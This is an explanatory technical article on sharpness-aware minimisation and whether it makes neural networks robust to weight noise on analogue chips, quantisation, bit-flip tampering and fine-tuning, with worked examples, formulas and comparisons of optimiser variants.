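# Sharpness-aware minimisation as a defence against weight perturbation

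## Weight changes and how sharpness measures sensitivity to them

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains neural networks so that small changes to their weights, the internal numbers adjusted during training, do little harm. Pierre Foret, Ariel Kleiner, Hossein Mobahi and Behnam Neyshabur introduced it in 2020 to raise accuracy on data not used in training. Researchers have since tested whether it also protects trained networks against changes to their weights. Such changes, called weight perturbations, come from imprecise hardware, rounding, tampering and further training. They vary widely in size and direction, so a method that protects against one kind may not protect against the others.

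### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. ResNet-18, a small image classifier common in this research, has about eleven million weights, while large language models have billions.

A loss function measures the network's error on one example, and its value is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. The training loss is the average over the training examples, and the test loss is the average over examples held out of training. A network generalises well if its performance carries over to the held-out examples. A low training loss does not guarantee this. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) point out in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that modern networks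 often have enough weights to fit even randomly labelled data.

The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. It points in the direction in weight space where the loss rises fastest, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way. SGD estimates the gradient g from a small random batch of examples, typically 32 to 512 (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*). It then replaces the weights w with w − ηg, where the learning rate η scales the step. SAM uses the same update but takes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher.

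### Where weight changes come from

A perturbation changes the trained weights from w to w + Δ. The harm depends on the size and direction of Δ.

Random weight changes arise above all in analogue memory chips. An ordinary processor spends much of its time and energy moving weights from memory to the arithmetic units. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) describes chips that avoid this by computing inside the memory. Each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. A voltage on the cell's row represents the input, the cell passes a current proportional to weight times input, and the currents add up along each column. For models that fit on such chips, studies project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia A100 processor.

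Storing weights as conductances makes them less precise. Programming leaves each conductance slightly off target, reading it adds noise, and the stored value drifts over time. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulation of one kind of resistive memory, the accuracy of the image classifier ViT-B/16 falls from 84.5% to 37.4% one day after programming, and that of the language model Phi-4 falls from 74.4% to 27.0%. Part of that loss comes from the 6-bit converters that read the column currents, which distort a layer's outputs but not its weights, so the figures overstate the effect of weight noise alone.

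Researchers usually model the weight errors as Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. In *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), the spread of the curve depends on both the weight and the largest weight. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, use a simpler model in which all the weights in a filter (a group that computes one output) share one spread, which depends on the largest of them. They defend the Gaussian assumption by arguing that a constant shift in the weights can cancel any constant bias, and that because every layer sums many products, the errors in the sums are roughly Gaussian even where the errors of single cells are not.

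Rounding is a different sort of change, made to save memory. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), a language model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits, which is small enough to fit on a single 80 GB processor. Basta's *Towards Green AI* (2026) describes a symmetric scheme in which the software divides each weight by a step size S and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. If the weights run from −0.7 to 0.7, four bits allow the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so S is 0.1 and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Eight bits allow −127 to 127, so S falls to about 0.0055 and the same weight becomes 0.2315. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) notes that the error of a weight inside the range is at most half a step. But a block of weights, typically 32 to 128 in Basta's account, may share one S,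 and a single outlier then makes S larger and the rounding coarser for the whole block.

The weights and the rounding scheme determine this error, and nobody chooses it to cause damage. At 8 bits the damage is usually slight. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* summarises work by Kurtic and colleagues, who ran more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 language models. Using 8-bit integers lowered benchmark scores by 1 to 3%, and 4-bit weights did about as well in many scenarios.

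An adversary with access to the stored weights, or an engineer running a stress test, can choose Δ to harm the network. Either case needs a limit on the size of Δ, since an unlimited change can ruin any network, and SAM trains against changes within a short distance of the current weights. Real tampering may exceed this limit. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes an attack that disturbs a graphics processor's memory until a stored bit flips. In the worst case, flipping one bit in one weight cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. That bit was the top bit of the exponent in a 16-bit number, and flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Protection against small changes gives no reason to expect protection against one this large.

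Fine-tuning, the last source, is further training on new data, for instance to make a general language model better at mathematics. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, treat the whole update as Δ and measure how much it raises the loss on the original kind of data, an effect called forgetting. Here Δ follows the gradient of the new task, so it is neither random nor deliberately harmful. It also improves the network on the new task, and a fair comparison has to hold that improvement fixed. The length of Δ varies widely too. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned their smaller models with learning rates from one millionth to one hundredth.

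### Flat and sharp minima

A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, w, and two minima. The loss is 0.10 + 50(w − 1)² near w = 1 and 0.12 + 0.5(w − 4)² near w = 4, so the first minimum has the lower loss. But moving the weight by 0.1 in either direction raises the loss to 0.60 at the first minimum and only to 0.125 at the second. The first minimum is called sharp and the second flat. The second derivative of the loss measures this sharpness, and is 100 at the first minimum and 1 at the second. Training that minimises only the loss favours the sharp minimum, even though the flat one is the better choice if the weight is expected to shift by 0.1.

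Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They studied flat minima to improve generalisation. Many weights at a flat minimum can be specified with low precision, whereas a sharp minimum requires high precision. A flat minimum therefore takes fewer bits to describe, and a principle from information theory holds that solutions with short descriptions generalise better. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also noted that one of their two flatness conditions amounts to a condition for fault tolerance, which others had already studied.

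Keskar and colleagues gave the idea much of its modern influence by comparing networks trained on small batches (256 examples) with networks trained on large ones (a tenth of the training set). They measured sharpness by using an optimiser to search for the weight changes that raised the training loss most, allowing each weight w to move by at most 0.001 × (|w| + 1). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a deep convolutional network reached 99.99% training accuracy with either batch size. Test accuracy was 89.24% with small batches and 87.26% with large ones. The sharpness scores were 8.68 with small batches and 925.32 with large ones. Because the training loss was near zero, these scores mean that the loss rose by about 0.09 and about 9.3 respectively. The optimiser ran for only ten iterations, so it may have missed larger increases.

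### The worst direction and the average direction

A network with millions of weights can be changed in endless directions, and it can be sharp along some and flat along others. Keskar and colleagues found that even at sharp minima, the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of the dimensions of weight space. When they confined the search to a random 100-dimensional slice, the large-batch network's sharpness score fell from 925 to 25.

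Two definitions of sharpness follow, both of which Wen and colleagues state for a perturbation radius ρ, where the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components:

- Worst-direction sharpness is the largest rise in loss that any change of length at most ρ can cause.
- Average-direction sharpness is the mean rise in loss over changes of length ρ in random directions.

The worst case can never be below the average, so an upper bound on worst-direction sharpness also bounds average-direction sharpness, though the bound may be very loose.

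Sharpness is related to curvature through the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of weights. The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature along it. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. For small weight changes at a minimum, the largest eigenvalue determines worst-direction sharpness and the trace determines average-direction sharpness.

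The largest eigenvalue and the trace can rank networks in opposite orders. For example, suppose networks P and Q have 100 weights each. P has an eigenvalue of 100 in one direction and zero in the other 99, while Q has an eigenvalue of 2 in every direction. Q's largest eigenvalue is much smaller than P's (2 against 100), but its trace is larger (200 against 100). A weight change of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 times the curvature in that direction, so an adversary can raise P's loss by 0.5 but Q's by only 0.01. A random change of the same length raises the loss by an average of 0.005 for P and 0.01 for Q. Q is therefore the safer choice against tampering, and P is safer against random noise.

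Many papers compute sharpness separately on groups of m training examples and average the results, which gives m-sharpness. This can only raise worst-direction sharpness or leave it unchanged, because each group gets its own most harmful change. The calculations may also not start from a true minimum. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) warns that trained networks are widely thought to stop at points where some eigenvalues are negative. Negative eigenvalues cancel positive ones in the trace and can make a network look flatter than it is.

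### Generalisation and robustness to weight changes

Researchers still dispute whether flat minima generalise better. *Flatness After All?* (2025) reports that researchers first relied on the top eigenvalue but now mostly prefer the trace, after experiments in which a larger top eigenvalue sometimes went with a smaller gap between training and test performance. An older objection, associated with *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), is that one can make a network's minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network computes.

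Sharpness fails to predict generalisation in a toy network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, with loss (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every input, and therefore the same test accuracy. Yet sharpness, measured by the trace of the Hessian, is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second.

Sharpness predicts damage from weight noise rather well. Adding 0.1 to b raises the loss to 0.01 in the first network and to 1 in the second. The difference vanishes if the noise is proportional to each weight, since raising b by a tenth of its value gives a loss of 0.01 in both. So a measure of sharpness is useful against a given kind of weight change only if it scales the weights as that change does. Jacobson and colleagues tie their noise to the largest weight for a similar reason, so that no training method can withstand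 the noise merely by making all the weights bigger. They call robustness to weight changes "closely related but distinct" from generalisation, and Watts and colleagues likewise treat robustness to later modification as a separate aim from test accuracy.

### Clean accuracy, accuracy after the change, and the drop

Experiments on weight perturbation yield three results that are easy to run together. Clean accuracy is test accuracy with the weights untouched. Accuracy after perturbation is test accuracy with the altered weights; where the alteration is random noise, the usual term is noisy accuracy. The drop is the first minus the second. Four invented models, with accuracies in per cent and drops in percentage points, show how far they can come apart:

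| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| B | 86 | 78 | 8 |
| C | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| D | 93 | 73 | 20 |

D is the best model on a reliable digital processor, and B is the best on the noisy chip. C has the smallest drop but is not the best choice on either. A small drop does not by itself make a network useful, since one that gives the same answer to every input has no drop. The comparison of D with A matters most for judging SAM. D beats A by three points both with and without noise, so their drops are the same, and D generalises better than A but is no more robust. Since SAM often raises clean accuracy, higher noisy accuracy alone does not show that it has made a network less sensitive to changes in its weights.

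Real measurements diverge in the same way. Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. With plain SGD, the network reached 79.31% clean accuracy and 47.09% under the strongest noise they tested. A network trained with random noise on its weights reached 77.05% clean accuracy and 61.36% under the same test noise, so its drop was about half as large. Noisy accuracy varied by two or three points from one draw of the noise to the next, so they averaged over ten draws and three separately trained networks.

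Papers on language models often report loss or benchmark scores instead of accuracy, and they tend to state the drop as a percentage of another model's drop. For example, Watts and colleagues found that under 4-bit rounding, the benchmark score of a one-billion-weight model with a late phase of SAM training fell 40% less than that of its conventionally trained counterpart. Before rounding, the SAM model scored 42.9 and the conventional model 43.2. They measured both drops from 43.2, which slightly favours the conventional model by adding 0.3 points to the SAM model's drop.

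## The min-max objective and how the algorithm computes it

SAM lowers the highest loss within a short distance of the current weights, whereas SGD lowers the loss only at the weights themselves. SAM therefore favours weights for which nearby weights also have a low loss. Finding the highest loss exactly is impractical with millions of weights, so the algorithm approximates it with a single gradient ascent step.

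### The objective

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, pose the problem as

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Here L is the training loss, ε is a change to the weights w, and ‖ε‖ is the length of that change. The inner maximisation finds the change of length at most ρ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts w to reduce that worst-case loss. Foret and colleagues also add weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of w.

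The worst loss equals L(w) plus the worst-direction sharpness, so SAM minimises the sum of the two, and ρ sets how much the sharpness counts. In the earlier example of a network with a single weight, the worst losses at ρ = 0.1 are 0.60 at the sharp minimum and 0.125 at the flat one, so SAM's objective is lower at the flat minimum. At ρ = 0.01 they are 0.105 and about 0.120, so the objective is lower at the sharp minimum, as it is in ordinary training. The two worst losses are equal at a radius of about 0.02.

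Foret and colleagues based this objective on a theorem about generalisation. With high probability, the expected loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within ρ of w, plus a term that grows with the length of w relative to ρ. The theorem assumes that random noise on the weights does not lower the expected loss on new data. The bound guarantees nothing for a network of practical size. With ResNet-18's eleven million weights and 50,000 training images, the added term exceeds 10 whenever w is longer than ρ, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

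The proof first bounds the average loss under Gaussian weight noise, then replaces that average with the maximum, which is larger. The argument therefore supports training under random noise at least as well as it supports SAM.

### One step uphill in place of the search

To solve the inner maximisation cheaply, Foret and colleagues treat the loss near w as a straight slope. With g for the gradient at w, the first-order expansion is

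L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·g

where ε·g multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the products. Since L(w) does not depend on ε, only ε·g matters. It equals ‖ε‖‖g‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when ε is as long as the radius allows and points the same way as g. Hence

ε = ρ g/‖g‖

and the predicted rise in loss is ρ‖g‖. Dividing by ‖g‖ discards the size of the gradient and keeps its direction, so ε has length ρ even where the slope is very gentle. The straight-slope approximation gets worse near the end of training, when the gradient shrinks and curvature accounts for more of the rise. Some variants take several ascent steps for this reason.

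The outer minimisation needs the gradient of L(w + ε) with respect to w, and ε itself depends on w. The chain rule gives

∇L(w + ε) + (dε/dw)ᵀ ∇L(w + ε)

where both gradients are those at the shifted point. The term with dε/dw accounts for the way the ascent direction turns as w changes, and it involves the Hessian. Foret and colleagues drop it to save computation and keep only ∇L(w + ε).

Danskin's theorem gives some justification for dropping the term, which would be zero if ε were the exact and only maximiser. The term appears only because one ascent step is an approximation. Foret and colleagues compared training with and without the term on a WideResNet, a convolutional image classifier, using CIFAR-10. The updates pointed in nearly the same direction for the first half of training and differed more near convergence. The version without the term reached the lower test error. Foret and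 colleagues call the reason unclear, and one network and one dataset are not enough to show whether the term is harmful in general.

### The algorithm

One SAM step, with SGD as the underlying optimiser, goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at w.
3. Compute ε = ρ g/‖g‖ and shift the weights to w + ε.
4. Compute the gradient g′ of the same batch's loss at w + ε.
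5. Undo the shift, and replace w with w − ηg′.

SAM uses the uphill shift only to compute a different gradient, then discards it. Each step therefore needs two gradient computations where SGD needs one, and they have to run one after the other because g′ depends on ε. To allow for this in their experiments on training image classifiers from scratch, Foret and colleagues let the runs without SAM continue for up to twice as many passes through the data, and reported the better of the normal and the doubled run.

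Sharpness-aware minimisation was linked to research on weight perturbation from the start. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) used a comparable inner step, but to make networks robust to altered inputs, such as images that an adversary has subtly changed. Foret and colleagues thought the closest work to theirs was perhaps a 2020 study by Sun and colleagues of random and adversarial corruption of a network's parameters.

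### A step worked by hand

Let the loss be L = ½(10w₁² + w₂²), a bowl ten times as curved along w₁ as along w₂. The algorithm starts at (1, 1) with ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05. The gradient is (10w₁, w₂), so at the start it is (10, 1), with length √101 ≈ 10.05.

| | Steep direction, w₁ | Shallow direction, w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient g | 10 | 1 |
| Ascent step ε | 0.0995 | 0.00995 |
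| Gradient g′ at w + ε | 10.995 | 1.00995 |
| After one SGD step | 0.500 | 0.950 |
| After one SAM step | 0.450 | 0.9495 |

SAM moves w₁ about 0.05 further than SGD does, but w₂ only 0.0005 further. The extra movement is a hundred times as large along w₁, although the curvature is only ten times as large, because curvature has two effects. A steeper direction has a larger gradient, so ε has a larger component along it. The gradient also changes faster in that direction, so the same shift increases it more. For a direction with curvature λ, the SAM gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 1 + ρλ/‖g‖, which here is 1.0995 for w₁ and 1.00995 for w₂.

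The multiplier grows as the weights approach the minimum, because ‖g‖ shrinks while ρ stays the same. SGD would settle at zero in this bowl, but SAM with these settings ends up alternating between w₁ = 0.033 and w₁ = −0.033, because each ascent step moves the weights 0.1 uphill before the gradient pushes them back across the minimum. A smaller learning rate makes these jumps smaller.

### Training under injected noise

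Noise-injection training replaces the maximum with an average. Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, write its objective as

min over w of E[ L(w + ε) ], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

where E denotes the average over random draws and σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. In each step the algorithm draws one random ε for the batch, computes one gradient at w + ε and uses it to update w. This costs about as much as SGD, since drawing random numbers is cheap. In their experiments Li and colleagues scale the noise on each filter by the length of the filter's weights, so that larger weights alone give no protection.

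In the bowl above, noise injection does not change the average step. A draw of ε = (0.1, 0) gives the gradient (11, 1) and moves the weights to (0.45, 0.95). The opposite draw, (−0.1, 0), gives (9, 1) and moves them to (0.55, 0.95). The midpoint, (0.50, 0.95), is where SGD moves them without noise. The same holds for every pair of opposite draws, because the gradient of a quadratic loss changes in proportion to the shift. The average loss under noise is L + 5.5σ², where 5.5 is half the trace of the Hessian. The added term is the same everywhere, so the average loss has the same gradient as L.

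Noise injection favours flatter regions only where the curvature varies from place to place. The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² is such a case. Its average loss under noise works out as

(ab − 1)² + σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴

With σ = 0.1, the noise adds about 1.00 to the loss at the sharp setting a = 10, b = 0.1, but only 0.02 at the flat setting a = b = 1. Without noise, both settings have zero loss, so SGD stays at either. Under noise injection, the average gradient with respect to a is 0.2 at the sharp setting, so SGD reduces a and moves towards flatter settings.

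SAM produces a pull similar to that of noise, but in a different way. Exactly at the sharp setting, the gradient is zero, so there is no ascent direction and SAM also leaves the weights unchanged. Just beside it, with ρ = 0.1, the ascent step moves b up to about 0.2 or down to about 0, depending on the side. The gradient with respect to a is 0.4 in the first case and close to zero in the second, so a network that jumps from side to side experiences an average pull of about 0.2 on a.

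Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with SGD on CIFAR-10 and found that random weight changes had to be roughly a hundred times as long as SAM's to raise the training loss by the same amount. The rise due to curvature grows with the square of the change's length, so if curvature alone caused both rises, the network would be about 10,000 times as curved along SAM's ascent direction as along an average one.

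Such long changes make training harder. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average squared gradient during noisy training, and one term in that bound grows with σ² times the number of weights and does not shrink with longer training. To address this, they train on a weighted mixture of the noisy loss and the ordinary loss. This takes two gradients per step, as SAM does, but neither gradient depends on the other, so two processors can compute them in parallel, even on different batches. Training then takes no longer than with SGD.

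### Groups of examples and the choice of radius

The objective is defined over the whole training set, but the algorithm computes a new ε for each batch. When Foret and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks, they split each batch of 256 images across eight processors. Each processor computed its own ε from its 32 images before they averaged the final gradients. This gives m-sharpness with m = 32, where m is the number of images used to compute each ε. Repeating the recipe on one processor, with one ε per batch, gives m = 256 and a different training objective, even though ρ and the batch size are the same.

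In Foret and colleagues' tests on a small ResNet, smaller groups (smaller m) tended to give better generalisation. Smaller groups also make the inner maximisation harsher. If two groups have opposite gradients at w, the gradients cancel and give a shared ε no direction, whereas separate perturbations raise the loss of both groups. But in a deployed network, a weight change from a noisy chip, rounding or tampering is the same for every input. Training with small m therefore protects against a combination of changes that never occur together, and better generalisation with small m is no evidence of better robustness to a shared change.

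Papers do not always use the term "m-sharpness" in the same way. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) contrasts the m-sharpness variant with "true SAM", which computes both gradients on the same batch. Under Foret and colleagues' definition, using one ε per batch is also m-sharpness, with m equal to the batch size.

Foret and colleagues chose ρ by trying six values from 0.01 to 0.5 and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out training images. The best value was 0.01 for photographs of house numbers, 0.05 for most CIFAR-10 networks and as much as 0.2 for one network on CIFAR-100. They recommend 0.05 as a default. Spread evenly over the weights of ResNet-18, a perturbation of that length would change each weight by about 0.000015, although the actual ascent step changes weights with large gradients more. They measured accuracy with the weights unperturbed,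 so 0.05 is a default for generalisation, and the best radius for withstanding noise or rounding could be quite different.

The default does not carry over to every task either. Mastromichalakis (2026), in *Temperon*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on four language-understanding tasks. With ρ = 0.05, SAM scored worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all four, and the average fell from 80.5 to 79.5. Radii of 0.02 and 0.01 avoided this drop but did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning. Some methods change ρ during training.

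### SAM on top of AdamW or Muon

SAM determines where to compute the gradient, and any optimiser can use that gradient to update the weights. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, so weights with large gradients take steps of about the same size as weights with small ones.

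This division can cancel part of SAM's effect. In the bowl example worked by hand, AdamW's first step moves each weight by the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. SAM enlarges the gradient along w₁ by 10% but does not change its sign, so the weights after that step are the same with or without SAM. Later steps differ because the running averages reflect how the gradients change over time. But the extra shrinkage SAM causes in steep directions under SGD does not reliably predict its effect under AdamW.

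Muon, a newer optimiser for language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It averages past gradients into a momentum matrix and replaces that with the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and of length one, a process called orthogonalisation. *Sharpness-Aware Muon* (Zhai, Yan and Zhang, 2026) combines Muon with SAM in a method called MuSAM. MuSAM computes ε and g′ as in the algorithm above, adds g′ to the momentum, orthogonalises the result and takes the step. Other versions also orthogonalise ε, which amounts to measuring its length in a different norm.

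The extra time varies more than the number of gradients would suggest, so the implementation evidently matters too. Mastromichalakis found that SAM made RoBERTa fine-tuning with AdamW take 1.97 times as long, and pretraining a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model with Muon 1.73 times as long. In *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that two-gradient methods took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long per epoch as Muon on a model of the same size.

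### Cheaper ways to find the ascent direction

Almost all of SAM's extra computation goes into g, which is used only to point ε in a direction that increases the loss. Computing g on part of the batch reduces this work. If g uses a fifth of the examples and g′ uses the full batch, a step takes about 1.2 gradient computations instead of 2. The fifth should come from the same batch, since an ε that raises the loss on some examples need not raise it on others. Li and colleagues warn that using two different batches in SAM may even harm generalisation. LookSAM instead recomputes the ascent direction only periodically. Training can also start without SAM and switch it on late.

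Zhai and colleagues' method MoMuSAM sets ε = ρ M/‖M‖, where M is Muon's momentum from the previous step. The optimiser already stores M, so the method needs only one gradient per step. M averages many batches, which makes it less noisy than the gradient of a single batch, but it is also out of date. Zhai and colleagues prove that the lower noise outweighs the delay if ρ shrinks in proportion to T^(−3/4), where T is the number of training steps. For 30,000 steps, their formula gives a radius of about 0.0004, roughly a hundredth of the usual 0.05. In their bound, the error from delay grows with ρ² and the error from batch noise grows with ρ, so the advantage may not hold at ordinary radii.

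MoMuSAM adds the momentum, whereas momentum-SAM, an earlier method for SGD, subtracts it. Geetika and colleagues explain that momentum-SAM's inventors observed the loss rising in the direction of negative momentum. Both choices can make sense. While the weights move steadily down a slope, successive gradients point in similar directions, and the momentum points uphill. When the weights jump from one wall of a valley to the other, as in the hand-worked bowl, each gradient points the opposite way to the one before, and uphill may be in the direction of negative momentum.

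Geetika and colleagues' own method, SOMA, reuses the gradient g′ from the previous step. It subtracts a scaled copy of the momentum from g′, so that ε reflects the peculiarities of the last batch more than the general trend, and then orthogonalises the result. The subtraction comes from F-SAM, a method based on the finding that the full-gradient part of the ascent direction made generalisation worse. Over T steps, SOMA needs T + 1 gradients, while SAM needs 2T. On the 124-million-weight model, SOMA took only 3% longer per epoch than plain Muon.

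How much the accuracy of the ascent direction matters depends on the aim. On a synthetic classification problem, Geetika and colleagues found that a random direction, once orthogonalised, did as well as SOMA's, so the benefit there cannot have come from pointing uphill. Accuracy matters more when defending against deliberate tampering, because an adversary looks for the most harmful change they can make, and training on a poor approximation of that change prepares the network for a weaker attack.

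## What the mathematics predicts about noise, rounding and worst-case changes

For a small change to the weights, the rise in loss depends only on the gradient, the Hessian and the change itself. Simple formulas therefore predict the damage from noise, rounding and tampering, and suggest which of them SAM should help against. These formulas are approximations and can be inaccurate for changes of realistic size.

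### Three formulas for the rise in loss

Watts and colleagues start from the second-order expansion of the loss. For trained weights w and a change Δ,

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. At a minimum g is zero, which leaves only the curvature term. Measured along the eigenvectors of H, that term is

½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + λ₃c₃² + …)

where each λ is an eigenvalue and each c is the component of Δ along the matching eigenvector.

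Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every weight has the same spread in every direction, so each c² averages σ². The average rise is therefore (σ²/2)Tr(H), as Jacobson and colleagues derive. The noise is equally likely to point uphill or downhill, so the gradient term averages to zero and the formula also holds away from a minimum.

An adversary who can move the weights a distance ρ does the most damage by moving them entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λmax, which raises the loss by (ρ²/2)λmax. This formula assumes the weights start at a minimum. Where the gradient g is not zero, the adversary can raise the loss by up to about ρ‖g‖ more.

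If rounding with step size S gives each weight an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −S/2 and S/2, the mean square of each error is S²/12. Products of two different errors average to zero, so only the diagonal entries of H contribute, and their sum is the trace. The average rise in loss is therefore (S²/24)Tr(H), the same as for Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.29S.

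In the earlier example, network P has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 of zero, and network Q has 100 eigenvalues of 2.

| Change | Predicted rise | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | (σ²/2)Tr(H) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Worst direction, ρ = 0.1 | (ρ²/2)λmax | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Rounding, S = 0.1 | (S²/24)Tr(H) | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Q is a hundred times as vulnerable to the noise as to the adversary, partly because the noise is a longer change. Noise of 0.1 on each of 100 weights has a total length of about 1, ten times the length of the adversary's change.

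The averages also don't show how much the damage varies from one noisy chip to the next. All of P's damage comes from one direction, so it depends on one random number. Half of all chips would raise P's loss by less than 0.23, and about 16% would raise it by more than 1.0. Q's damage depends on the sum of 100 random numbers and usually lies between 0.7 and 1.3. Large eigenvalues cause most of this variation, so a training method that lowers only the largest few might prevent some of the worst cases even if the trace hardly changes.

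### The step from 8 bits to 4

Over the same range of weights, 8 bits give 256 levels with 255 gaps between them, and 4 bits give 16 levels with 15 gaps, so a 4-bit step is 17 times as wide as an 8-bit one. Damage grows with the square of the step, so the formula predicts 289 times as much damage at 4 bits. The symmetric scheme described earlier leaves one level unused at each precision, which raises the ratios to about 18 and 329.

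Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step and quadruples the damage. Halving the trace halves the damage at any precision, which has about the same effect as adding half a bit of precision. To make 4-bit rounding as harmless as 8-bit rounding, a training method would have to cut the trace by a factor of 289.

A 289-fold increase can still be small in absolute terms. If 8-bit rounding raises the loss by 0.0001, the predicted rise at 4 bits is about 0.03. Practical 4-bit schemes also give each block of weights its own step, which is narrower than a single step shared by the whole network would be.

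The assumption that errors are independent and evenly spread is less reliable when rounding is coarse. With the 4-bit step of 0.1 from the earlier example, every weight smaller than 0.05 in magnitude becomes zero, so its error is the negative of the weight. If most of the weights in a block are that small, rounding sets them all to zero, and the products of different errors need not average to zero.

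### The length of noise and SAM's radius

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of d weights has a length close to σ√d. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, so √d is about 3,300. Noise with σ = 0.001 therefore has a length of about 3.3, which is 66 times SAM's default radius of 0.05.

Low worst-direction sharpness within the radius guarantees little about noise of that length. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic and no change of length 0.05 raises it by more than 0.01. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is then at most 8, and the noise could in principle raise the loss by as much as 44 on average.

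The true rise is far smaller, because most directions are much flatter than the steepest one. Noise and the worst-case change do equal damage when

ρ = σ √(Tr(H)/λmax)

The ratio under the root is 1 for P and 100 for Q, and is roughly the number of directions as steep as the steepest. Li and colleagues found that random changes to ResNet-18's weights had to be about a hundred times as long as SAM's to do the same harm. If that factor of a hundred holds at a radius of 0.05, SAM's ascent step does as much damage as noise of about 0.0015 per weight. But SAM trains against that damage along one direction at a time, while noise spreads over all of them.

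### Which curvature SAM reduces

SAM's objective contains worst-direction sharpness, which suggests that SAM should lower the largest eigenvalue. But the algorithm only approximates that objective, using one ascent step and a gradient that omits a term, so Wen and colleagues analysed the algorithm itself. They assumed that the radius and learning rate are very small, and that the minima form a smooth connected surface along which the weights can move from sharper to flatter points.

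They also considered ascent-direction sharpness, the rise in loss after one step of length ρ along the gradient. Minimising this quantity exactly would favour minima whose smallest non-zero Hessian eigenvalue is low, even if the largest is high. Very close to a minimum, the gradient can point along any curved direction, depending on where the weights sit, so an optimiser could make the measured rise small by approaching the minimum along its least curved direction.

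SAM avoids this because of the term it omits. When SAM uses the whole training set at each step, it first follows ordinary gradient descent to the surface of minima, then jumps from side to side. The gradient gradually lines up with the steepest eigenvector. Wen and colleagues prove that in a quadratic bowl the jumps settle at a distance of ηρλ/(2 − ηλ) from the minimum, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. With η = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and λ = 10, the distance is 0.033, which matches the earlier worked example. On a curved surface of minima, the jumps also make the weights drift towards places where the largest eigenvalue is lower. The drift per step is proportional to ηρ², so halving the radius ρ cuts it to a quarter.

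With a batch size of one, SAM reduces the trace instead. Wen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a loss of the form F₁x₃² + F₂x₄², where F₁ and F₂ are positive functions of two other weights, x₁ and x₂, and F₁ is the larger. Every point with x₃ = x₄ = 0 is a minimum, and the curvatures there are proportional to F₁ and F₂. Full-batch SAM moves along these minima to the point with the smallest F₁. If each term is the loss on a separate example, and SAM perturbs the weights for one example at a time, each ascent step depends only on that example's curvature. SAM then moves to the point with the smallest F₁ + F₂.

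Full-batch SAM should therefore protect mainly against worst-case changes, and SAM with single examples mainly against noise and rounding. Practical batches lie between these extremes, and Wen and colleagues warn that the alignment with the steepest eigenvector may not hold for them. Watts and colleagues trained with small batches, so they expected their SAM runs to reduce the trace approximately. This extrapolation is reasonable, but no theorem covers it.

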